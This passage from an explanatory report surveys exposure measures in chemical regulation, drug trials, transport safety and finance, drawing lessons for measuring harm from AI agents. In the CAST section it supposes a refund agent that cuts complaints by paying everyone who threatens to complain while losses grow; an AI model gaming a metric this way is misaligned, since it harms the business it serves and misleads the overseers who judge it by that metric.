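The threshold for the safety report comes from HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator. To get permission, companies must first send a testing proposal to the European Chemicals Agency, according to *The Registration Process*, guidance from HSENI's Irish counterpart, the HSA.

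Under REACH, a higher tonnage leads to more testing of how dangerous a substance is. Tonnage is a rough basis for deciding how much testing to require, because a thousand tonnes of a chemical made and used up in sealed factory equipment may reach fewer people than ten tonnes of a perfume ingredient. REACH partly accounts for this by also varying the exact requirements with use and exposure.

### Testing the descriptors against people's urine

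Nobody can measure everyone's contact with every chemical. *Scientists rank thousands of substances according to potential exposure level* (2014), a news article, reports that the US register lists about 80,000 chemicals, with 700 to 1,000 added each year. Researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore asked whether a few easily obtained facts about a chemical could predict how much of it people take in. A similar test for AI agents would check whether counts of users or permissions predict what agents do to people.

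*Updates on EPA's High-Throughput Exposure Forecast (ExpoCast) Research project* (Wambaugh, 2014) describes the main test. A national health survey had measured chemicals in urine samples from a cross-section of Americans. The researchers used these measurements to estimate daily intake of 106 chemicals, assuming a steady rate of intake. They then looked for the descriptors that best explained the differences in intake between chemicals. The candidates included categories of use and physical properties such as how easily a chemical evaporates. As a check, the researchers added two random variables, and the best five-descriptor model included neither.

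The five descriptors it kept were production volume and four yes-or-no facts:

- whether both consumer products and industry use the chemical
- whether only industry uses it
- whether it is the active ingredient of a pesticide
- whether it is another ingredient of a pesticide

Together these explained about half of the variation in average intake between chemicals, and the same five worked for every age group, both sexes and all weight groups. If the logarithms of predicted and actual intake follow a joint normal distribution, the predictions have a 75% chance of identifying which chemical in a random pair has the higher intake.

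An earlier attempt by Wambaugh, Setzer and colleagues (2013), *High-Throughput Models for Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization in the ExpoCast Project*, did much worse. It combined two detailed models of how pollution travels through the environment with a simple marker for indoor or consumer use, and the marker was the most predictive. The detailed models covered only distant sources such as factories, while people took in far more of the chemicals they used at home.

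The main successor is *Consensus Modeling of Median Chemical Intake for the U.S. Population*, by Ring, Arnot and colleagues (2019). They added blood measurements and combined 13 predictors, using each only for the routes from source to person where it was relevant.

| Model | Chemicals measured in people | Share of variation explained | Chance of picking the higher of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 82 | About 14% | 62% |
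| 2014 | 106 | About 50% | 75% |
| 2019 | 114 | About 80% | 85% |

These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers calculated them on the same chemicals used to fit the models. Ring and colleagues acknowledge that extending the results to unmeasured chemicals requires the strong assumption that those chemicals behave like the measured ones.

How people used a chemical mattered more for intake than how much of it industry made. In the 2019 model, use in consumer products raised intake about 145-fold relative to the overall average. With the other predictors included, production volume had a clear positive association with intake only for pesticides. Poor data may be part of the reason. Companies reported volumes in broad bands, and many volumes were confidential, so Ring and colleagues had to fill in an average. Such errors usually weaken an association, as in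 the misclassification example, so volume may matter more than the model suggests.

Even good descriptors can produce very inaccurate estimates for individual chemicals. For bisphenol A, used in some plastics, the 2014 model's central estimate was 25 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, close to an earlier estimate of 35. For triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient, the central estimate was roughly 2,000 times too low, and even the top of the model's 95% range was about 30 times too low. Wambaugh explains that the model treated triclosan as a typical active pesticide ingredient, and people take in very little of most of those. An agent could be misclassified in the same way if a company registered it as an internal tool and then let customers use it.

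The 2019 model is best at identifying chemicals that people hardly take in. Ring and colleagues made predictions for roughly 480,000 chemicals and were 95% confident that typical intake of almost 99% of them was below one microgram per kilogram of body weight per day. Another 1,880 chemicals had intakes that might be more than a hundred times that level, but these predictions were very uncertain, with a typical 95% range covering more than eight powers of ten. The highest prediction depended on an assumption that one compound might make up a large part of some food packaging. An inspector who investigated the ten highest predictions could therefore spend the whole year on chemicals whose intake had been overestimated.

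In *Over-Exposed*, a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, Denison argues that exposure data are too unreliable to justify setting aside untested chemicals because their estimated exposure is low. He cites di-butyl phthalate, a plastic softener whose highest levels in Americans were about ten times an earlier estimate based on industry data and expert judgement. Experts had also assumed that certain flame retardants would stay inside furniture and computers, until measurements showed rising levels in people around the world. Denison would raise a chemical's priority if there were evidence of exposure, but would not lower it just because that evidence was missing.

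This is a good rule for agents too, but it creates a lot of work, because inspectors then have to treat every undocumented deployment as a possible priority. The 2019 model partly addresses Denison's point by using the upper end of each range instead of the central estimate. But it can't do this for every chemical, because about 30% of those the researchers examined didn't clearly fit any of the model's four routes. Phillips (2025), in *Gap-Filling Methods for Exposure Modeling*, reports that information on use is still missing for many chemicals, and that EPA researchers now predict it from a chemical's structure.

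The urine and blood tests also measure only intake. They don't show whether people who took in more of a chemical became ill more often, so they support the construct validity of the descriptors but not their ability to predict harm. To set priorities by risk, researchers compare estimated intake with the dose at which a chemical starts to have biological effects. *Comparison of physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling platforms for developmental neurotoxicity* found two chemicals for which that dose was only 1.1 and 1.2 times the estimated intake. Ring and colleagues report that the ratio is more than a million for many others. With gaps that large, even a crude exposure estimate can be useful. However, Kvasnicka and Chiu (2024) point out that most chemicals in commerce lack the animal data needed to set such doses in the usual way.

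### An indicator that improved while deaths rose

Measuring something closer to the harm can also mislead, as doctors discovered in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes it as a test of the idea that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would help patients survive.

The trial began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first gave patients a drug openly to find out who responded. Only those who responded entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared survival among patients whose indicator had already improved under treatment.

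In April 1989, the organisers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. If the average was the same in both groups, the death rates were about 10 per 100 person-years on the drugs and 4 on placebo. The organisers continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it for the same reason.

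Less serious events gave no warning of the extra deaths. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) reports that non-fatal events, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, and that nobody knew how the drugs caused the deaths. A doctor without a comparison group would have seen fewer extra heartbeats, no rise in complications, and some deaths of the kind heart patients suffer anyway.

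A shop could make a similar mistake with its refund agent if it treated complaints as a sign of wrongful decisions and adjusted the agent until complaints fell. The agent could reduce complaints by paying everyone who threatens to complain, while the shop lost more money than before. This would be another case of Goodhart's law. To find out whether an adjustment helps, the shop has to compare losses with and without it.

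### What carries over to agents

A shop can make that comparison more easily than a chemicals regulator, because it can send a random half of its messages to the adjusted agent and the rest to the old one, then compare the money lost. A regulator can't randomly assign people to live without plastic softeners. For rare and severe events, though, the shop may need far more runs than it has, and drug companies face a similar shortage of data.

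Rules that tighten with quantity also transfer fairly well to AI agents. A regulator could require basic records from every agent, security tests for agents that handle more than a set number of payments a month, and an outside audit above a higher number. In the chemicals research, production volume alone was a weak guide to intake, which suggests that thresholds for agents should also reflect what an agent does and whom it reaches.

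The greatest difference is that agents change. Denison describes a chemical's hazard as an intrinsic property that stays largely the same across time and place, while exposure changes. Toxicity tests from twenty years ago therefore still apply to the same substance. An agent's hazard rate can change as soon as its supplier updates the model or the shop rewrites the instructions or adds a tool. Attackers also adapt, so the rate can rise even if the agent stays the same.

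An update therefore makes a clean record less informative. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 runs a month, and the shop replaces the model after three clean months. The 30,000 clean runs put the old version's hazard rate below 1 in 10,000. After 500 clean runs, the new version's own record only rules out rates above about 1 in 170. If the change was small, the old runs are still some evidence about the new version, but the shop can only judge how much weight to give them until it has tested both versions on the same requests.

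Updates have an advantage too, because a supplier can correct a fault in every deployment within hours, whereas a drug company can't alter pills that patients have already swallowed. But a bad update can cause a common failure, in which one fault affects many deployments at once. Whether an update raises or lowers the hazard rate, a shop can assign its clean runs to the right version only if it logs the model, instructions and tools used in each run, including any changes the supplier makes without telling it.

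## Exposure measures in transport

Regulators of medicines and chemicals often have to set exposure thresholds before much harm has appeared. Transport researchers have decades of records on both crashes and travel, so they can check which units of exposure predict harm and how quickly harm grows with exposure.

### Miles and departures

Commercial flights in the US had 1.1 deaths per 100 billion passenger miles over roughly the past decade, while cars and other light vehicles had about 690, according to a 2026 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study reported by the aviation news site AviationPros. The second row below converts these rates into deaths per trip, assuming a 750-mile flight and a ten-mile drive.

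| Deaths in the US | Flying | Driving | Driving compared with flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 billion miles | 1.1 | 690 | About 630 times as many |
| Per 100 million trips (illustration) | 0.8 | 6.9 | About 8 times as many |

Flying is more dangerous outside the United States. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives a rate of one death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide for 2018 to 2022, a slightly higher risk than that ten-mile American drive.

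The better unit of exposure is the one more closely tied to the risk. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for measure*, argues for counting departures, because a flight's risk hardly depends on its length. Of the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents from 1987 to 2006, only one got into trouble at cruising altitude, and the other 14 did so while taking off, climbing, descending or landing. By this reasoning, flying from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is about three times as risky as flying nonstop, but a rate per mile would not show the difference because the distance is practically the same.

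The risk of driving is spread almost evenly over the trip, as Perkins notes in *Science News*, so a traveller can compare one flight with a number of miles by car. Perkins reports a risk of death of just under 1 in 10 million per nonstop US flight for an earlier decade, including the passengers who died on 11 September 2001. At the recent average rate for cars, driving about 14 miles carries the same risk.

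Even two rates per mile may not be comparable. In *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, Evans, Frick and Schwing examine the widely quoted figures of 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air and 24 by road. The air figure counts passengers killed per passenger mile, while the road figure counts everyone killed per vehicle mile. The road figure is also an average across all roads, but people who drive instead of flying mostly use rural motorways.

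An agent's run resembles a flight if most of the danger lies in one step, such as making a payment. Counting tool calls is then like counting a flight's miles, because extra lookups raise the count but add little danger.

### People who drive little

Drivers who cover few miles a year tend to crash more often per mile. Researchers call this the low-mileage bias, and it can make a group that drives little look dangerous. *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* (Rolison and Moutari, 2017) compares US drivers' deaths from 2002 to 2012 with how much each age group drove. The table shows the risk for drivers aged 70 and over relative to drivers in their sixties.

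| Unit of exposure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Minutes | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Miles | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Risk-exposure density | 1.09 | 1.22 |

The deaths are the same in every row. Men over 70 made nearly as many trips a year as men in their sixties (813 against 826) but drove fewer miles (6,258 against 8,409). Dividing deaths by miles instead of trips therefore makes the older men look much worse.

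Low-mileage drivers may have more crashes per mile because they drive more in towns, where each mile has more opportunities for a crash. High-mileage drivers do much of their driving on motorways, which have no junctions or crossing pedestrians. Another possible explanation is that older people with poor sight or memory drive less. Rolison and Moutari doubt that this is the main reason, because low-mileage drivers had higher crash rates at every age in earlier research. Errors in self-reported mileage also contribute, since people who underestimate their mileage look more dangerous per mile. The difference in crash rates shrinks but does not disappear when researchers use odometer readings.

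Rolison and Moutari proposed risk-exposure density as a better unit. It multiplies the number of trips by the average minutes per mile, so frequent, slow driving counts for more. This almost removes the difference between the age groups, but a driver who doubles the length of every trip at the same speed has no more exposure than before. That makes it hard to know whether the index corrects the bias or overcorrects it.

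Some of the remaining difference comes from vulnerability. According to the AAA Foundation, a US road safety research organisation, drivers aged 80 and over have by far the highest death rate per mile, but on every other measure it examined, their risk is comparable to that of drivers in their twenties or thirties. Their death rate is higher largely because they are frailer.

The same bias could affect small agent deployments. If a shop lets simple software answer routine questions and sends only disputed refunds to its agent, the agent will have few runs and a high error rate per run. Another shop that sends everything to an identical agent will have a lower rate, because most of its runs are easy.

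### Traffic raised to a power

Highway engineers don't assume that crashes rise in proportion to traffic. They estimate the relationship from many similar roads or junctions, using what they call a safety performance function. In its simplest form:

**expected crashes = a × Vᵇ**

V is the traffic volume, a is a constant for that type of site, and b is the elasticity, the percentage change in crashes when traffic rises by 1%. Doubling the traffic multiplies crashes by 2ᵇ and crashes per vehicle by 2ᵇ⁻¹.

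| Elasticity b | Crashes when traffic doubles | Crashes per vehicle when traffic doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 1.32 | × 0.66 |
| 0.7 | × 1.62 | × 0.81 |
| 1.0 | × 2.00 | × 1.00 |
| 1.2 | × 2.30 | × 1.15 |

At b = 0.7, a busier road has more crashes but fewer per vehicle, while at b = 1.2 crashes per vehicle rise with traffic too. Elasticities below 1 are plausible where dense traffic slows everyone down. Elasticities above 1 are plausible where vehicles mostly endanger each other, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of vehicles. The same would apply to agents that can disrupt one another. Doubling their number from 100 to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900.

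The elasticity also shows when a ranking by exposure works. With σE and σh for the spread of log exposure and log hazard rates, and ρ for the correlation between them, the slope of log risk on log exposure is:

**b = 1 + ρσh/σE**

If hazard rates are unrelated to exposure, b is 1. If heavily used agents are safer, b falls below 1, but deployments with more exposure still have more expected harm on average as long as b is above 0. In the earlier illustration where ranking did no better than chance (σE = 1, σh = 2, ρ = −0.5), b is 0.

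### Safety in numbers

Pedestrians and cyclists are the best-known case of a low elasticity. Elvik and Goel (2019), in *Safety-in-numbers*, combined published estimates and found coefficients close to 0.40 for all groups of road users. If the number of cyclists doubles and motor traffic stays the same, crashes rise by about a third and the risk to each cyclist falls by about a third. If motor traffic doubles too, the two coefficients sum to 0.8 and crashes rise by about 74%, so counting only cyclists would miss half of the exposure.

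Estimates vary widely between places. Another paper titled *Safety-in-numbers*, on 239 pedestrian crossings in and around Oslo, found coefficients of 0.05 for motor vehicles, 0.07 for pedestrians and 0.12 for cyclists. With a coefficient of 0.07, twice as many pedestrians would mean only 5% more crashes.

People disagree about whether having more cyclists on the road makes each cyclist safer. Drivers who meet cyclists every day may learn to look out for them. But safer conditions, such as separate cycle paths, may also lead more people to cycle. Elvik and Goel conclude that the evidence cannot establish which explanation is right, because virtually all studies compare different places at one time. They found a stronger effect across whole cities than at single junctions, but either explanation could account for this, since both drivers' habits and cycle paths differ between cities.

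Poor counts can also create the appearance of safety in numbers. Researchers may count cyclists at a junction for a few hours and treat the result as its usual traffic. Random errors in log volume multiply the estimated elasticity by

**variance of true log volume / (variance of true log volume + variance of the errors)**

If errors in the measured volumes vary as much as the true volumes, the estimated elasticity will be 0.5 when the true elasticity is 1. Misclassified exposure weakens estimates in epidemiology in the same way.

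How much the dispute matters depends on how the result is used. An inspector ranking junctions can use the pattern whatever its cause, but a city that wants to make cycling safer by getting more people to cycle needs the effect to be causal. A regulator who limits agent runs to reduce harm also needs to know the causal effect. With a causal elasticity of 0.4, halving the number of runs would cut harm by only 24%. If the true elasticity is 1 and inaccurate run counts have made it look like 0.4, the same limit would cut harm by half.

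### Trains times road vehicles

A collision at a railway crossing requires both a train and a road vehicle. The US Department of Transportation's accident prediction formula therefore starts by multiplying the number of trains a day by the number of road vehicles a day. The product is 10,000 for a crossing with 10 trains and 1,000 vehicles a day, and also for one with 2 trains and 5,000 vehicles a day.

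The formula then raises the product, after a small adjustment, to a power of about 0.3 to 0.4, depending on whether the crossing has gates, flashing lights or only signs. With a power of 0.37, doubling both kinds of traffic multiplies predicted accidents by 1.67 rather than 4. Further factors adjust this exposure-based estimate for features such as train speed and the number of tracks.

Researchers tested such formulas by using them to rank crossings from most to least dangerous, then counting how many recorded accidents happened near the top of the list. The "power factor" is the share of accidents at the top 10% of crossings divided by 10%, so a random ranking would score about 1. In the 1980s, Faghri and Demetsky compared five formulas on crossings in Virginia and found that the federal formula performed best.

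Predicting the right number of accidents proved harder than ranking crossings. As crossings became safer, the formula predicted too many accidents, so officials periodically multiplied its results by correction factors, which were about a half or less by the early 2010s. Multiplying every prediction for one type of crossing by the same factor doesn't change the ranking within that type. An inspector choosing among crossings with signs could therefore have used an outdated formula quite well, but its forecast of next year's accidents would have been far too high.

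### Combining a prediction with a short record

The federal formula's last step combines the prediction with the crossing's own accident history. A crossing with two accidents in five years may be unusually dangerous or may have been unlucky. Road engineers deal with the same uncertainty using the empirical Bayes method, which takes a weighted average:

**estimate = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed, with w = 1/(1 + k × predicted)**

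The prediction comes from similar sites, and k measures how much true averages differ between sites that have the same prediction. If all such sites were equally dangerous, k would be 0 and a site's record would get no weight, because any differences between the sites' records would be due to chance.

The weights follow from two assumptions. A site's crashes vary randomly around its true average in a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The true averages of similar sites follow a gamma distribution, with the predicted number m as its mean and km² as its variance. After y crashes, the best estimate of the site's true average is

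**(m + km × y)/(1 + km)**

which is the weighted average above.

If the prediction is 0.5 crashes and k is 1, then w is 2/3. For a site that had two crashes, the estimate is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.0, half the recorded count. For a site that had no crashes, the estimate is 0.33 rather than zero.

The method also guards against a common mistake. Suppose an inspector visits every site that had two crashes, recommends changes, and finds an average of one crash in the next period. The changes may seem to have halved the danger, but the method predicts an average of 1.0 even without them, an effect called regression to the mean. Companies that retrain an agent after a bad month can easily make the same mistake.

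The method suits early deployments because it can be used before there is a record and relies more on the record as the record grows. With k = 1, a refund agent with 0.5 predicted wrongful refunds gets two thirds of its estimate from the prediction. After enough runs for the predicted number to reach 5, the prediction contributes only a sixth. Actuaries call a similar weighting credibility, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to pricing insurance for robotaxis that move into new conditions.

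The prediction is the hard part for agents because it requires a reference group of similar deployments with known exposure, companies that detect harmful events in the same way, and enough deployments to estimate k. The group must include agents that have done no harm, which incident databases leave out. If many agents each have an expected 0.5 harmful events, about 61% will have none by chance. The rest will average 1.27, so a prediction based only on agents with an incident would be about two and a half times the correct value.

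### How many miles a safety claim needs

Automated vehicles have already been through the early period that agents are in now. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The rate for human drivers in the United States was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. If their rate was close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles of driving.

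By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. That is almost the first of these distances, which is enough only if there are no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The software also changed over those miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites Waymo's figure of 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total was added in the following six months.

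A clean safety record can be weak evidence of safety when few crashes would be expected anyway. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Based on the rate for human drivers in the same areas, 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been exactly as dangerous as those drivers, the chance of seeing no fatal crashes would still have been about one in three.

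Rates of less severe events can be compared sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions are far more frequent than severe ones, and that large differences between two rates can be detected in fewer miles than small ones. It considered 6.1 million miles with trained operators enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in minor collisions, though that distance would provide almost no information about the rate of deaths.

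### Miles per disengagement

Before companies had driven many miles without drivers, people often compared them by miles per disengagement. This figure depended on the routes each company chose and how cautious its test drivers were. A driver who took over early might prevent a crash but would make the company's figure worse. Companies that wanted a good figure therefore had a reason to encourage drivers to wait longer before taking over, even though this was riskier.

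Reporting miles per event instead of events per mile also distorts comparisons. In Waymo's example, going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash and going from 750,000 to 1,000,000 both add 250,000 miles, but the first reduces crashes per mile by 50% and the second by 25%. For the same reason, if a shop reports runs per wrongful refund, its latest improvements may look larger than they are.

### Crash reports without mileage

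Since 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports cover incidents that never reach the news, but they come without the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Teoh and colleagues point out that no national rule requires companies to report mileage, and that companies other than Waymo publish little or none.

The crash counts also need a lot of cleaning. Between July 2021 and December 2024, companies filed 1,692 records, which Teoh and colleagues reduced to 977 separate incidents because companies and their contractors often reported the same one. Using the descriptions, they then removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold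 for reporting damage, so the number of reports could fall without any change in safety.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in early driverless operations in San Francisco, Waymo had a lower crash rate per mile than human drivers, while its former competitor Cruise had a significantly higher one. Waymo had driven about a million miles and Cruise about three quarters of a million. Among the driverless crashes that might have been reported to the police, 64 involved Waymo and 41 involved Cruise. Ranking the two companies for inspection by either crash count or miles driven would therefore have put Waymo, the safer company, first.

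Without mileage data, researchers can still learn something by comparing types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files reports, but its method cannot measure crash rates. If junction collisions make up a smaller share of one company's crashes than of another's, the first company may have a lower rate of junction collisions or a higher rate of other crashes.

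A method called quasi-induced exposure uses drivers who were not at fault in crashes as a sample of who is on the road. Teoh and colleagues' figures allow a simple version. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle 2 times and were struck 13 times. Among human drivers these two counts must be equal, because each crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. The ratio of 2 to 13 suggests that Waymo's cars are good at not hitting the vehicle in front. It could also mean that they brake in ways that get them hit, and only mileage can distinguish between these explanations. Per mile, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, although with only 13 crashes that difference could be due to chance.

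### Adjusting for where the cars drive

Even with mileage, a robotaxi company may drive on more dangerous streets than the average driver. Waymo therefore adjusts the human crash rate it compares itself with:

**adjusted human rate = sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)**

Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3.2. A robotaxi company that does 70% of its driving in the centre should compare itself with 6.2, the average human drivers would have if they split their driving the same way. If the company has 4 crashes per million miles, its rate is above the unadjusted human average but below the adjusted one.

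The table compares Waymo's latest figures, which run to June 2026, with figures for 2021 to 2024 from Teoh and colleagues at a US insurers' road safety institute. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways but did not adjust for where Waymo drove within each urban area. Both sets of figures are the number of vehicles involved in injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Independent study: Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Company figures: Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
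|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| All areas studied | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The two totals agree closely, although the analyses account for unreported crashes differently. Waymo counts more of its own minor injury crashes and raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Teoh and colleagues instead leave out robotaxi crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported.

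The adjustments make a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is more than five times the independent estimate. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on the dense streets it uses, instead of drivers across the whole urban area. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, however, Waymo's own comparison is less favourable to the company than the independent one.

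Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes that might have been reported to the police, across all severities, was 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 implied by its adjusted human rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites an analysis of insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where it has operated. Their shared weakness is that Waymo supplies the mileage.

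The averages combine very different kinds of crash. Waymo uses the eleven crash types from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Its injury crash rate was 96% below the human rate for crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% below for rear-end crashes, which made up about half of the remaining injury crashes.

Some of the difference in injuries arises because some Waymo cars had nobody inside to hurt, rather than because of how they drove. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Of the empty cars' crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for the occupied cars. Miles driven empty also count in the denominator, so a rate per passenger mile would be higher.

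Human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous. The rates being compared must also count the same thing, either crashes or crashed vehicles. US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles with the first number would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Anyone counting incidents between two companies' agents would likewise have to choose whether to count each incident once or once per agent.

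### Whether near-collisions predict crashes

Serious crashes are rare, so researchers also count traffic conflicts, in which two road users would collide if neither braked or swerved. The expected number of crashes is the number of conflicts multiplied by the chance that a conflict ends in a crash. Conflict counts are a good substitute for crash counts only if that chance is similar across the drivers or places being compared.

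There is some evidence that near-crashes can be used in place of crashes to study risk on the road. In the 100-Car study, researchers in Virginia recorded ordinary drivers for about a year and found roughly ten near-crashes for every crash. Guo and colleagues analysed the recordings in 2010 and found that crashes and near-crashes rose and fell together, although estimates based on near-crashes understated how much particular factors increased crash risk.

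Aviation shows that accident counts do not always track the risk of death. According to Barnett, accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while accidents that killed most of the people on board fell by a factor of eight. From 1990 to 1996, major US airlines with more non-fatal accidents tended to have fewer passenger deaths, so inspecting the airlines with the most accidents would have tended to target the safer ones.

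The contrast probably arises because a near-crash on the road is usually the start of a crash that someone avoided, while many minor aviation accidents have little connection to disasters. AviationPros lists tail strikes, landing gear problems and damage on the ground among the most common accidents of 2025, and few of these would have killed everyone on board if they had gone slightly worse.

For the refund agent, the closest equivalent to a traffic conflict is a wrongful refund that a clerk stops just before payment. It has the same cause as a wrongful refund that gets through, so it should be more informative than complaints about slow replies. But the number of stopped refunds also depends on the clerk, just as the number of disengagements depended on test drivers. A tired clerk stops fewer wrongful refunds, so the count falls while losses rise. To tell whether a falling count reflects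 a better agent or a less careful clerk, the shop could have a second person check a random sample of the payments the clerk approved.

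## Exposure measures in finance and insurance

Banks and insurers usually measure exposure in money, whereas transport researchers use miles and trips. These monetary figures help determine how much capital a bank must hold or what a customer pays for insurance, so companies have long had reasons to keep them low.

### Expected loss on a credit line

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan as:

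**expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default**

The probability of default is the chance that a borrower stops paying within a set period, usually a year. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower will owe at the time of default, and loss given default is the share of that amount that the bank won't recover.

Suppose a firm has a credit line of €1 million and has drawn €200,000. Firms in trouble tend to use up their credit before they default, so the bank assumes that this one would first draw 40% of the remaining €800,000. Exposure at default is then €200,000 + €320,000 = €520,000. With a default probability of 1% and a loss of 45%:

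**1% × 45% × €520,000 = €2,340**

Counting only the money already drawn would give an exposure of €900, and counting the whole credit line would give €4,500. The result therefore depends heavily on the 40%, known as the credit conversion factor. Banks can estimate it from what earlier borrowers drew before they defaulted.

In lending, "exposure" means the amount at stake in a single default, which is narrower than its meaning when it counts runs or miles. In the identity for the refund agent, this amount and the share lost are both part of severity, and the number of loans corresponds to the number of runs.

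Expected loss also doesn't show how large losses can be in a bad year. A bank with 1,000 of these credit lines expects ten defaults a year. If the borrowers default independently, the bank will have more than 21 defaults in less than one year in a thousand. If their finances all depend partly on the economy, with a correlation of 0.2, the standard formula for bank capital raises that one-in-a-thousand threshold to around 145. Exposure and expected loss are the same in both cases. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) explains that banks cover expected losses through interest and provisions, and hold capital for losses beyond that.

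### Notional value and money at risk

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. Its notional value is the sum on which the two parties calculate those payments. In an interest rate swap with a notional value of €100 million, one bank might pay 3% a year and receive 2.5%. Neither party hands over the €100 million, and the bank pays only the difference of €500,000 a year.

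If one of the banks fails, the other loses roughly what it would cost to replace the contract at current prices. Gross market value adds up these replacement costs. Gross credit exposure is smaller because it is calculated after offsetting what two parties with several contracts owe each other. The figures below come from *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) by ISDA, the industry's trade association, which summarises data from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

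| Derivatives traded outside exchanges, end of 2025 | US$ trillion | Share of notional value |
|---|---|---|
| Notional value | 844.6 | 100% |
| Gross market value | 22.8 | 2.7% |
| Gross credit exposure | 3.4 | 0.4% |

Notional value is almost 250 times the gross credit exposure, and collateral reduces the possible losses further. The measures can also move in opposite directions. ISDA reports that the notional value of US dollar interest rate derivatives rose by 8.9% during 2025, while their market value fell by 0.3%.

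The choice of measure also changes how important smaller dealers look. According to BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025), the 65 large, regularly reporting dealers held 89% of the market by notional value but only 67% by gross market value. Smaller dealers held the rest, so their share was three times as large by gross market value (33%) as by notional value (11%).

Market value can also understate exposure. A new swap is usually worth close to zero, but it can turn into a large debt if interest rates move, so bank rules add an allowance for future changes in value.

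Like the notional value of a derivative, the value of the transactions an agent handles can exceed the amount at risk. For example, an agent that matches €10 million of invoices a month to orders but cannot pay any of them puts far less than €10 million at risk.

### Size as a guide to operational losses

Banking's closest equivalent to an agent's mistakes is operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, long allowed banks to measure this risk by income. Under the simplest method, described in BIS's *Basic indicator approach*, a bank had to hold capital equal to 15% of its average gross income over three years, leaving out any year with zero or negative income.

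Basing capital requirements on income made them easy to calculate, but income is a questionable measure of how much can go wrong. A bank whose income fell by half for three years would have to hold only half as much capital, even if it still had the same staff, computers and customers. KPMG (2014) reports that the committee came to reject the underlying assumption that operational risk rises in a straight line with revenue. It also found that the simpler methods on average required too little capital.

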